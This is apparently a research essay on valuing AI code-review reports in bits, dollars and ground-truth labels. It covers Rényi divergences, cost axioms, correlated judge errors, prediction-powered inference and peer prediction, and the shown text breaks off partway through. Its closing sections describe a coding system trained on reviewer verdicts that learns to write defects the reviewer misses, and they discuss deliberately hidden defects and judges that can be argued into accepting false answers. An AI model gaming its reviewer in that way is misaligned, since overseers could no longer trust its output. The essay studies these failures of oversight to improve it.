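Moscarini and Smith also show that when a run is cheap, a buyer will want roughly log p / log ρ runs, where p is the price of a run relative to the stakes. If the price fell to a tenth, the buyer would order about 4.5 more verdicts per change, or 3.3 more probability reports. Buyers order fewer runs of the better process because each run leaves less uncertainty for the next one to reduce.

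With more than two states, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines ρ. Suppose a change can be sound, carelessly broken or deliberately sabotaged. One reviewer has a ρ of 0.6 for telling sound changes from careless ones and 0.95 for telling them from sabotaged ones. Another has a ρ of 0.8 for careless changes and 0.9 for sabotaged ones. If no other pair is harder to separate, the second reviewer is better in the long run, and each of their reports is worth about two of the first reviewer's. This holds even if sabotage is rare and the buyer isn't especially worried about it, because after enough runs almost all the remaining errors involve sabotage.

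### From a rate to an interval

A vendor who sells to unknown buyers would want the stronger guarantee that, after some number of runs, one process is better for every buyer. In 1951 Blackwell asked whether this could happen when neither process ranks above the other on a single run. It can, and Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*.

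One of their examples, from a 2014 paper by Azrieli, has the same numbers as our verdict and probability processes. With ten or more runs per change, no buyer does better with the verdicts than with the probability reports. Probability reports leave buyers either certain or exactly undecided, so any advantage of the verdicts is greatest for the buyer with a cutoff of one half, and we only need to check that buyer to confirm the result.

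The general condition uses a family of measures called Rényi divergences. For any order t above zero except 1, the divergence between the reports on defective changes and the reports on sound ones is

Rₜ = 1/(t − 1) × log₂ Σ P(y | defective)ᵗ P(y | sound)¹⁻ᵗ

As t approaches 1, the formula approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Higher orders give more weight to rare reports that are very strong evidence, and at t = ∞ only the strongest possible evidence counts. All these divergences add up over independent runs, so ten runs have ten times the divergence of one. Mu and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, one process is better than another for every buyer after enough runs if and only if all its Rényi divergences are higher, including when the two states are swapped.

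The dominance ratio of process P over process Q is the largest m/n for which n runs of P are at least as good as m runs of Q for every buyer. It equals the smallest ratio of P's Rényi divergence to Q's. For example, we can use it to compare the verdict process with a cheaper reviewer who is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors on each run.

| Measure | 90% reviewer | 80% reviewer | Ratio |
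|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, t = ½ | 1.47 | 0.64 | 2.29 |
| Rényi, t = 1 | 2.54 | 1.20 | 2.11 |
| Rényi, t = 2 | 3.02 | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| Rényi, t = ∞ | 3.17 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Mutual information, one run | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.91 |

For every buyer who orders enough verdicts, one verdict from the better reviewer is worth between 1.58 and 2.29 verdicts from the cheaper one. If the better reviewer charges 10 dollars per verdict, all such buyers should choose the cheaper reviewer when it charges less than 4.37 dollars and the better reviewer when the cheaper one charges more than 6.31 dollars. Between those prices, the choice depends on the buyer.

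The upper figure, 2.29, comes from how fast errors disappear, and it is the rate that Moscarini and Smith's index gives for any fixed decision. The lower figure comes from the strongest evidence each reviewer can produce. If all n verdicts from the better reviewer agree, the odds are 9ⁿ to 1, and the cheaper reviewer needs 1.58n agreeing verdicts to match that. With more verdicts than this, the cheaper reviewer can produce stronger evidence than the better one's n verdicts ever could, and somebody who acts only on evidence that strong will prefer the cheaper reviewer. Mu and colleagues have to include such people because they ask for a guarantee that covers every decision at a given number of runs. They point out that the lower and upper rates are almost never equal.

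For the probability process, the interval has no upper end. Over many runs, each run is worth at least 1.36 verdicts, but someone who acts only on certainty wouldn't trade one for any number of verdicts, since verdicts never provide certainty. The formula for the dominance ratio assumes that no report is conclusive, so this result comes from calculating the errors directly. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (Verhagen, Tomamichel and Haapasalo, 2024) covers reports that can rule out a state, and shows that this greatly changes which divergences a buyer needs to compare. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (Farooq, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to more than two states by replacing the Rényi divergences with versions that compare all the states together.

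Mu and colleagues show that a buyer can narrow the interval to a single rate only by choosing how to weight a family of measures called Rényi divergences. A measure must be a weighted mix of these divergences if it adds up over independent reports, never rises when someone degrades the data, and is finite whenever the strength of the evidence has a limit. Under any such mix, the better reviewer's verdict is worth between 1.58 and 2.29 of the cheaper reviewer's verdicts, and the weights determine where in that range. Mutual information isn't such a mix, because it doesn't add up over verdicts on the same change, although its ratio of 1.91 happens to fall inside the range.

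Whether two processes are comparable can also depend on the other evidence a buyer holds. Mu and colleagues prove that if one process has higher Rényi divergences than another, then, again apart from borderline cases, some third source of information makes the first process better for every buyer who has that source. This can happen even if neither process is better for every buyer without it.

### What accuracy should cost to produce

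The theory of what information costs to produce is less settled than the theory of what it is worth. Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that "there is no general way of defining units for information". One response is to state how costs ought to behave and see which formulas are left. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, do this with four axioms:

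- Two processes that are equally informative in Blackwell's sense cost the same.
- Two independent reports cost the sum of their separate costs.
- A process that produces a report only with probability α, and otherwise produces nothing, costs α times as much as one that always produces it.
- Processes with nearly the same statistical behaviour have nearly the same cost.

These axioms leave only one kind of formula. If P(y | i) is the probability of report y in state i, the cost is

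C = Σ βᵢⱼ Σ P(y | i) log [P(y | i) / P(y | j)]

where the outer sum runs over all ordered pairs of states i and j, and the inner sum over all reports. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and βᵢⱼ is a price for evidence that favours i over j when i is true. Each ordered pair has its own price.

For a verdict that is right with probability p in either state, the cost is proportional to (2p − 1) log [p/(1 − p)]. The prices in the table are scaled so that 90% accuracy costs 10 dollars.

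| Accuracy | Cost in dollars | Bits | Dollars per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.73 | 0.278 | 17.0 |
| 90% | 10.00 | 0.531 | 18.8 |
| 99% | 25.62 | 0.919 | 27.9 |
| 99.9% | 39.21 | 0.989 | 39.7 |
| 99.99% | 52.39 | 0.999 | 52.5 |
| 100% | No finite price | 1 | No finite price |

Going from 90% to 99% accuracy multiplies the cost by 2.56 but the bits by only 1.73. Under these axioms, each extra nine at high accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds a nearly constant cost of about 13 dollars. A 2026 METR note on measuring the ability of AI agents suggests counting reliability in nines when the last few percentage points matter most.

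The probability process doesn't fit the formula, because Pomatto and colleagues assume that no report can rule out a state. If the process's "certain" answers were wrong one time in a thousand, it would be equivalent to a 99.9% reviewer who answers half the time. By the third axiom, it should cost half of 39.21 dollars, or about 19.60. At 10 dollars it would be a better deal than the verdicts, even though the verdicts cost less per bit.

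Many economists have used mutual information as the cost of information instead. Pomatto and colleagues object that this puts far too low a cost on certainty. In their example, a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and each toss gives evidence about which side. If costs were proportional to mutual information, an infinite number of tosses would cost only 3.6 times as much as one. They accept mutual information as a cost of processing existing information, such as reading a newspaper, but not as the cost of producing it, such as reporting the news.

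Setting a separate price for each pair of states also accounts for some questions being harder to answer than others. Suppose income per head in a country is a whole number of dollars between 20,000 and 80,000. Learning whether it is above 50,000 provides about one bit, and so does learning whether it is even. But finding out whether it is even requires measuring income to the dollar. If the price for each pair falls with the square of the distance between the two states, the formula makes the even-or-odd question thousands of times more expensive to answer with the same accuracy. A developer might also pay far more to tell a sabotaged change from an honest mistake than to tell either from a sound change, even if the answers provide the same number of bits.

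The cost of evidence can also depend on which conclusion it supports. A search for bugs may occasionally prove that a program is defective by finding one, but a test that occasionally proves a program has no bugs is much harder to find. Pomatto and colleagues make the same point with Karl Popper's example of black and white swans. If a program is equally likely beforehand to have bugs or not, the two kinds of test can provide the same number of bits, so a cost based on mutual information would be the same for both.

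### Buying reports one at a time

A buyer who can see each verdict before ordering the next can save a lot of money. If the buyer orders verdicts on a change until the numbers of passes and fails differ by two, this takes 2.44 verdicts and costs 24.40 dollars on average, and the result is right 98.8% of the time. Five verdicts ordered together cost 50 dollars, and the majority is right 99.1% of the time. The formula of Pomatto and colleagues also gives a cost of 24.40 dollars for 98.8% accuracy, as expected, because they built their axioms partly on Abraham Wald's 1945 model of buying samples one by one.

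But ordering verdicts one at a time takes longer. If each verdict takes an hour, the buyer saves 25.60 dollars and waits an extra 1.44 hours on average. Ignoring the small difference in accuracy, ordering this way is worthwhile only if an hour's delay costs less than about 18 dollars. That may be true for a change that can wait until tomorrow, but not when the delay leaves an agent or a team idle.

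Buying information in steps also makes its expected cost depend on the buyer's prior beliefs. Bloedel and Zhong prove this, under some regularity conditions, for people who can choose the cheapest way to buy in steps. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the usual argument against such dependence, which is that if a market sets the price, or producing the information has a physical cost, we may expect everyone to face the same cost whatever they believe. Bloedel and Zhong reply that this assumes people buy all their information at once.

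For example, a buyer at L = 20 could sensibly block a change as soon as fails lead by one and ship it once passes lead by three. This rule takes an average of 3.20 verdicts for a sound change and 1.24 for a defective one. The average cost per change is about 22 dollars when half the changes are defective and about 32 dollars when 1% are, although the price of a verdict and the rule's error rates are the same in both cases.

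### Counting all the costs

If two processes can each run any number of times, it seems fair to compare each at its own best number of runs. The METR note describes a measure that does this, the expenditure-adjusted score. It is the free score that the buyer would value as much as using the agent and paying for the best amount of work. The buyer has to say how much money a better score is worth, and the result can also be given as an amount of money.

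In our example, where a shipped sound change is worth 100 dollars, the measure gives the following values per change after subtracting the cost of the reports.

| Process and way of buying | Net value, L = 1 | Net value, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, number fixed in advance | 30.00 dollars | 10.50 dollars |
| Probabilities, number fixed in advance | 17.50 dollars | 17.50 dollars |
| Verdicts, one at a time | 30.00 dollars | 21.00 dollars |
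| Probabilities, one at a time | 30.00 dollars | 30.00 dollars |

At L = 1 the buyer orders a single verdict and stops, because a second verdict isn't worth 10 dollars. The exchange rate of 1.36 verdicts per probability report applies to much larger numbers of runs. A buyer at L = 1 who fixes the number of runs in advance would prefer the probability process only if each run cost less than about 4 cents. An automated monitor might be that cheap, but an expert reviewer won't be. If the buyer can order one report at a time, the probability process does as well as the verdict process at L = 1, even at 10 dollars a run, because its reports show which changes need another run.

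The METR note recommends counting every cost, including that of running experiments, not just computing or human time. Some of these costs conflict with the axioms. Computing fits them fairly well, since ten runs of an automated reviewer use roughly ten times as much computing as one. A human reviewer, however, has to read the surrounding code first. If the reading costs 40 dollars and each judgement costs 10, one verdict costs 50 dollars and ten verdicts on the same module cost 140, not 500. Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant costs may not suit cases where fixed costs are large. The reusable checker is the extreme case, since nearly all its cost is fixed.

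Validation is also a fixed cost. If a buyer tests the verdict process on 200 cases and settles each one with a perfect check that costs 50 dollars, the validation costs 10,000 dollars. Spreading this over 1,000 verdicts doubles the price of a verdict and raises the price of a bit from 18.8 to 37.7 dollars. Spreading it over 100,000 verdicts adds only 10 cents to each.

Another popular measure is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. Erol and colleagues call this the cost-of-pass in a 2025 paper that the METR note summarises. If attempts are independent, it equals the expected cost of retrying until an answer is correct. They also define a frontier, the cost of the cheapest option for each problem, whether that is an available model or a human expert.

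This works for tasks where anyone can recognise a correct answer for free, but it is a poor guide to buying oversight. A coin toss that cost 1 cent would provide a correct pass or fail for 2 cents on average, compared with 11.11 dollars for the verdict process, but it carries no information. The buyer would need to know the answer already to tell when the coin was right and stop tossing.

The cost of checking can also change which of two models is cheaper. A model that costs 1 dollar per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 5 dollars, while one that costs 4 dollars and succeeds 60% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 6.67 dollars. If checking each attempt costs another 50 dollars, the first model costs 255 dollars per success and the second costs 90. The METR note points to GDPval, an evaluation of AI on professional tasks, whose cost measures do include expert review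 and human rework.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

All the long-run results above assume that the runs err independently, but recent measurements show that AI judges don't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In just over half of those shared mistakes, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the items.

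Researchers often summarise such results as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

This is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise. It approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied the formula to ten judges who compared pairs of answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged labels for online shopping.

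| Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit for any number of such judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

A developer who pays 21 judges and counts 21 independent votes therefore underestimates the price of each effective vote by a factor of eight. The panels can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. The effective number of votes describes the precision of an average vote, so it doesn't convert directly into bits or payoffs.

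Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family adds more information than a new prompt does. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Even a modest number of shared errors invalidates the long-run exchange rate. Suppose the verdict process is still right 90% of the time, but 4% of changes look to it exactly like the opposite kind, so that sound changes look defective and defective ones look sound. Suppose also that its remaining errors are independent from run to run. The correlation between two runs is then 0.32, which is within the range in the table.

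| Runs per change | Error if all errors are independent | Error if 4% of changes mislead every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 4.2% |
| 11 | 0.030% | 4.0% |

More runs can't bring the error below 4%, and even an unlimited number would provide only 0.76 bits per change. At L = 20, unlimited verdicts on all ten changes would be worth 0.8, compared with 5 if the errors were independent. Above L = 24 they would be worth nothing. If runs of the probability process are still independent, four of them are better for every buyer than any number of verdicts, so the rate of 1.36 no longer applies. Testing single verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem, since the process is right 90% of the time whether or not its errors are independent. The buyer has to run the process several times on changes whose true state is known and check how often the runs are wrong together.

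## Can ground-truth labels serve as the unit, and what if there are none?

A buyer can discover shared errors only by testing reviewers on changes whose true state is known. Since a careful developer has to buy some ground-truth labels anyway, it could price every other report by the number of labels the report saves. This unit, the label equivalent, is the most practical of the four candidates because labels have a market price (50 dollars for a perfect check in the running example) and nobody has to quantify the harm a defect does.

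### Correcting many reports with a few labels

The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 AI-written changes are defective. An automated reviewer flags 30% of them as defective, but it may be too strict, so engineers determine whether 100 randomly chosen changes are actually defective. The reviewer flagged 28 of those, and only 22 were defective, so it overstates the rate by about six percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

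Let s be the truth about a change (1 for defective, 0 for sound) and y the report on it. The estimate is

average of y over the unlabelled changes + average of (s − y) over the labelled ones

The second term removes the reviewer's bias on average, however bad the reviewer is, as long as the labelled changes are a random sample. With unlimited reports, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the n labels, and the estimate has variance Var(s − y)/n. Using labels alone would give Var(s)/n. For the verdict process, s and y differ on 10% of changes, so Var(s − y) is 0.1, while Var(s) is 0.25. Combining n labels with the reports therefore gives the same variance as using 2.5n labels alone.

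The buyer can do slightly better by multiplying every report by a weight λ. The variance of s − λy is

Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, y) + λ² Var(y)

This is smallest when λ = Cov(s, y)/Var(y), where it equals Var(s)(1 − r²), with r the correlation between report and truth. The saving factor is therefore

1 / (1 − r²)

The factor is 2.78 for the verdict process, where r is 0.8, and 2 for the probability process, where r² is 0.5. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with yes/no reports and randomly chosen labels, unless it also models how errors depend on the individual case.

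Label equivalents are closely related to the Brier score. For calibrated probabilities, r² is the share of the original Brier loss that the reports remove, which is 0.125 out of 0.25 for the probability process. The better version of that process, which settles six in ten changes, has a factor of 2.5. It provides more bits than the verdict process but saves fewer labels.

### The aim fixes the unit

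The saving factor applies only to estimating the overall defect rate. A buyer who needs all ten changes settled beyond doubt gets a different result.

| Process | Saving factor for estimating the defect rate | Labels saved per ten changes when all must be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2.78 | 0 |
| Probability | 2.00 | 5 |
| Ranking | 1.00 | 6.9 |

The order reverses between the two buyers. Verdicts save the second buyer nothing, because none is certain and all ten changes still need a perfect check. The ranking has a factor of 1 for the first buyer because it looks the same whether a batch contains two defects or eight. Rankings of unlabelled batches therefore add no information about the defect rate to a set of fully labelled batches.

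Even that figure depends on how the buyer uses the labels. Suppose the buyer takes one label from a random position in each of many ranked batches and records the position. Changes near the top are nearly always defective and those near the bottom are nearly always sound, so only labels from the middle are hard to predict. Correcting for position reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.088, a factor of 2.84, which is slightly better than the verdicts achieve.

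### What a report is worth in labels

Unlimited reports are realistic only if they are nearly free. If N changes have reports and n of those also have labels, the set is worth

n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls this kind of figure effective human labels. In simulations with 1,000 judged items, AI judges multiplied the labels by about 1.5 at an r² of 0.4 and by about 2.3 at 0.6. Below 0.2 they weren't worth the trouble.

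*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human ratings an evaluator needs to reach a chosen precision. If 200 human ratings would be enough and r² is 0.7, then 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings give the same precision. However many AI ratings are added, the evaluator still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings. A thousand AI verdicts therefore have no fixed value in labels, because they can only multiply the precision of the labels used to correct them and are worth nothing without any.

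Choosing the cheapest mix of labels and reports for a given precision does lead to a price. If a label costs c, a report is worth buying only if it costs less than

c × ((1 − √(1 − r²)) / r)²

At 50 dollars a label, a verdict is worth 12.50 dollars and a probability report is worth 8.58 dollars. Each costs 10 dollars, so a buyer who only wants the defect rate should buy verdicts but not probability reports. The saving is small. Matching the precision of 100 labels, which cost 5,000 dollars, takes about 57 labels and 171 verdicts, which cost about 4,590 dollars. If a verdict cost 10 cents, the best mix would be about 38 labels and 1,140 verdicts, for about 2,020 dollars.

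These prices also depend on how common defects are. If only 1% of changes were defective, the same verdict process would have an r² of 0.066 and a factor of 1.07, and a verdict would be worth at most 85 cents.

### A judge no better than the system it judges

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that matters most for new AI systems, which are often better than any available judge. Suppose a model is right in a share b of cases, and a judge's yes/no grades match the truth in a share a. If a is at least one half but no greater than b, then r² is at most 0.5. The judge's grades can then at most halve the number of labels needed, even if the grades are unlimited and the correction is perfect.

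The condition is less strict than it sounds. A rubber stamp that approved every answer would match the truth in a share b of cases, so the theorem covers every judge that is right more often than not but does no better than the rubber stamp. Such a judge can still be useful. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge catches all its errors but also rejects an equal number of correct answers. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, the same as the rubber stamp, yet its saving factor is 1.8. The limit doesn't apply to the verdict process because only half of the ten code changes are sound. If 95% were sound, its factor would fall from 2.78 to 1.34.

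Agreement rates, the figure people most often quote for AI judges, are misleading here. The rubber stamp has 90% agreement but saves no labels, because its grades never vary. A judge with 90% agreement can also overstate or understate a model's score by up to ten points, and the error can differ between models. Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing a correct ranking of models one or two points apart would require agreement above 99% for every one of them.

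Using a judge's own answers to yes/no questions as the answer key can reverse a ranking. If every model under test is right wherever the judge is right, a model that repeats all the judge's mistakes scores 100%, and a model loses a point for each mistake it corrects, so the best model comes last. In this situation the saving factor is at most 1.125. Random errors do much less harm. In one of the paper's experiments, a judge that made random errors and was right only 60% of the time still ranked the models almost correctly.

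Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. On MMLU, GPT-4 was 84% accurate as a judge and Llama 3 70B was 79%. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where AI judges reportedly agreed with experts 85% of the time, GPT-4's factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects changed little. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six of them.

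Letting the judge state probabilities instead of picking one answer raised the factor in every case, though it stayed below 2 for the strongest models. A judge that is clearly better than the model can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

These models are now old, but the theorem compares a judge with the model it evaluates, so it applies equally to later generations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measured the error rates of seven then-current judges using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two answers. It shows that a corrected judge can give a more or less precise estimate than human labels alone, depending on those error rates and the score being estimated. Such votes are hard for any judge to predict because human preferences are noisy. If the votes split evenly and a judge matched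 70% of them with symmetric errors, the saving factor would be only about 1.19, so an evaluator estimating how people would vote would still have to ask about 84% as many people as without the judge.

Arawjo also found that, on rating scales, ordinary significance tests on uncorrected AI scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". This is likely because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random noise. Prediction-powered corrections kept false findings near the intended 5%.

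### Certifying a failure rate

A developer may only need to show that a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this by estimating a judge's two error rates from a small labelled set and then applying the judge to a much larger set. As with the red-teaming judges earlier, the error rates determine what share of outputs the judge would flag if the true failure rate were exactly the limit. The developer certifies the system only if the flagged share is below this figure by a margin that allows for chance variation in both sets.

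The margin can cancel the judge's entire contribution. Suppose the limit is 5%, the judge has the same error rates as the verdict process, and the developer has 10,000 verdicts and 200 labels, ten of them for failures. The table shows roughly how low the estimated failure rate must be for certification at the usual 5% risk of error.

| Evidence | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 2.5% |
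| Verdicts, with error rates estimated from the 200 labels | 0.6% |
| Verdicts and labels, with prediction-powered inference | 2.8% |
| Verdicts, with error rates known exactly | 4.3% |

If the judge's error rates are estimated, the developer would do better to ignore its 10,000 verdicts. When nearly all outputs are good, a small error in the estimate of how often the judge flags good outputs matters a great deal. Feng, Shen and colleagues call the difference between estimated and known error rates the oracle gap, and they found it in every practical method they tested. They accept less statistical power than prediction-powered inference provides because their method shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

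In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which they also estimate from the labels. This introduces some bias but reduces variance. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they treated cases separately according to the judge's confidence.

### Where to spend scarce labels

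Judges are usually more reliable on some tasks than on others, so a developer can save labels by concentrating them where the judge is weak. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The number of labels for each task should be proportional to

√(wA/c)

where w is the task's importance, c is the price of a label, and A is the variance that remains after the best correction, Var(s)(1 − r²) in the notation above. If one code base has four times as much remaining variance as another, it should get twice as many labels, not four times as many. If its labels also cost four times as much, both should get the same number.

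The developer doesn't know A beforehand, but each label reveals a little about it. Ye and colleagues therefore update the allocation as labels arrive, favoring tasks whose A is still uncertain. In simulations, they matched the precision of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%. Kim also finds modest savings. With two groups of 500 items, one with an r² of 0.8 and the other 0.3, the best split needs 94 human ratings to provide as much information as 200. An even split would need about 101.

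*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that reliable rankings require continued human sampling unless the judge is perfect, so a developer with a good judge still has to keep buying labels. Stopping as soon as the results look good also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops.

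### Scoring reports against each other

For some questions, nobody can obtain ground-truth labels. Peer prediction instead scores each reviewer by comparing their reports with another reviewer's. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes a version in which each reviewer's pay is the mutual information between their report and a peer's. Honest reporting is the best strategy because processing data can't add information, so a reviewer who distorts their report without knowing the peer's can't increase their pay.

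Although the payment is in bits, these are bits about the other reviewer's report, so they may not be the unit this comparison needs. Suppose two reviewers judge the same code changes, half of which are defective.

| The two reviewers | Bits they share with each other | Bits one gives about the defect | Bits both give about the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0.742 |
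| Each right 90% of the time, but both wrong about the same 4% of changes | 0.471 | 0.531 | 0.645 |
| Both fail the longer half of the changes, and length is unrelated to defects | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When reviewers' errors are independent, the shared information understates what each reviewer knows. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives the same example in general form. But when reviewers share errors, the score rises while together they reveal less about the code. In the last row, they earn the highest possible score for measuring length. The score counts agreement on an error as information, just as it does agreement on the truth, so it measures claimed information that nobody has verified.

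Peer scores measure information about the truth only if the truth is all that the reports have in common. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes this, on the grounds that separately run models process their inputs separately. But AI judges' errors are correlated, as reported earlier, so running models separately isn't enough to ensure that they share only the truth.

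Robertson also shows how to do without a peer by running one reviewer repeatedly. The method reruns the reviewer on the same case and on fresh cases, and compares how soon each set of runs matches the original report. With the right scoring rule, the average score equals the information the report carries about which case the reviewer saw. This removes the understatement in the first row, but a reviewer who looks only at length would still score a full bit.

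#### Tests on language models

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, turned the idea into a practical test for text. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises, plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus 1. A model that guesses scores zero on average.

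They tried this on ten kinds of task, including translation, summarisation and peer review. In each, they instructed about 30 versions of a model either to do the work faithfully or to distort it or make little effort. The score clearly separated good work from bad in all ten. When they asked the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, which response was better, its answers clearly separated the two in only four, or in nine if it could also see the source.

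The score held up fairly well when Robertson and Koyejo altered the responses, for example by padding them or changing the case of every fifth letter. On one summarisation task it still gave a faithful pair a higher score than a mixed pair 71% to 76% of the time, against 54% to 67% for the judge that saw the source. But all four alterations raised the average score, even though none added content. The researchers acknowledge that responses can share "unhelpful overlap", and they did not test systems that deliberately maximise it. They knew which responses were faithful because they had written the instructions, so the experiments verify the method for those ten tasks and those kinds of distortion.

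In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on seven datasets, scoring each response against a reference response. AI judges matched human ratings best but were easier to manipulate than scores based on mutual information. Their theory, too, assumes that the response and the reference have nothing in common except the task.

#### Measuring peer prediction in labels

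Labels can serve as the unit even for peer prediction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, ask what share of tasks an employer would have to check against ground truth to motivate workers as well as a given peer prediction scheme does. A share of 0 means that the scheme motivates no better than random pay, and 1 means that it works as well as checking everything. They cite earlier simulations in which peer prediction did about as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided workers were already making a reasonable effort. On 1,000 tasks, such a scheme would save about 200 checks.

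These 200 labels measure the effort a scheme brings out, so they are not interchangeable with the labels that prediction-powered inference saves. Hard-working reviewers can still all miss the same errors. The calculation also assumes that workers honestly report what they see.

### Partial substitutes for an answer key

A developer who can't get ground truth can still look for evidence from outside the reviewing process. An expert panel is the most familiar source, but its labels show only whether a verdict agrees with the panel. If a panel misses one defect in five and never flags a sound change, it will call 40% of changes defective when the true rate is 50%. Prediction-powered inference will then converge on 40% as the developer buys more of the panel's labels. Ye and colleagues recommend averaging several human labels per task because people differ from one another and from their own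 earlier judgements. Averaging reduces this noise but not the errors that all the experts share.

People's choices can also reflect something other than the quality an evaluator wants to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple predictors that used only surface features of answers, such as length, and reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with many of the votes without assessing what the answers say.

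Delayed outcomes are stronger evidence because reviewers' opinions don't influence them. If a change causes a failure six months after release, the developer can use that outcome to score the original forecast with a proper scoring rule. But delayed outcomes reveal only defects that cause visible trouble in changes the developer shipped. Suppose the developer ships only the changes that the verdict process passes, and 10% of them prove defective. The process may have filtered out many defective changes, or it may have passed changes at random from a code base where 10% of all changes were defective. To tell which, the developer has to check some of the rejected changes too. The outcomes may also arrive after the developer has replaced the reviewer whose forecasts they would score.

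Planted errors give an immediate and certain answer, but only about the kinds of errors planted. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and had people confirm the effect of the edits. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made a claim go further than its evidence. Seven AI judges in four subject areas looked reliable on the wording-only edits, keeping their verdict after 94.5% of them, but they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have made a difference.

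The judges were also about 12 percentage points better at noticing edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it more confident. A test with only the first kind of edit would have overrated them. Planted errors also can't be used to estimate how common real errors are, and a high detection rate for ordinary planted bugs doesn't show that a reviewer would catch defects that an AI system was deliberately hiding.

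## Does the price hold when the system being checked adapts to the check?

The prices so far are based on fixed error rates, with the verdict process rejecting 90% of defective code changes and 10% of sound ones, whoever wrote them. This is reasonable for an archive of old changes, which can't adapt to the reviewer. But developers also use verdicts to train the AI system that writes the code, and some oversight processes let the system argue its case before the overseer decides. The cases that reach the overseer then depend on how the overseer judges.

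Suppose a developer rewards a coding system for every change that passes the verdict process. The system can earn more reward by writing fewer defective changes, or by writing defects that the process misses. If training only makes defects harder to catch, and half of all defective changes now pass, each verdict provides 0.147 bits instead of 0.531, and the price of a bit rises from 18.8 to 68 dollars. A buyer who still trusts the old error rates does worse than the price increase suggests. If a shipped defect loses five times what a sound change gains (L = 5), and the buyer ships every change that passes, the value of ten verdicts falls from 2.0 to −8.0, because 36% of passed changes are now defective instead of 10%.

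### A judge who believes everything

A judge can be right most of the time without providing any oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol in which an AI agent chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose between the answers to the paper's school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything would accept a false answer as readily as a true one, but on these problems it would match the verdict process, at 0.531 bits or more per evenly balanced question, for almost no money.

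They therefore measure how much better the agent does by telling the truth. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₀

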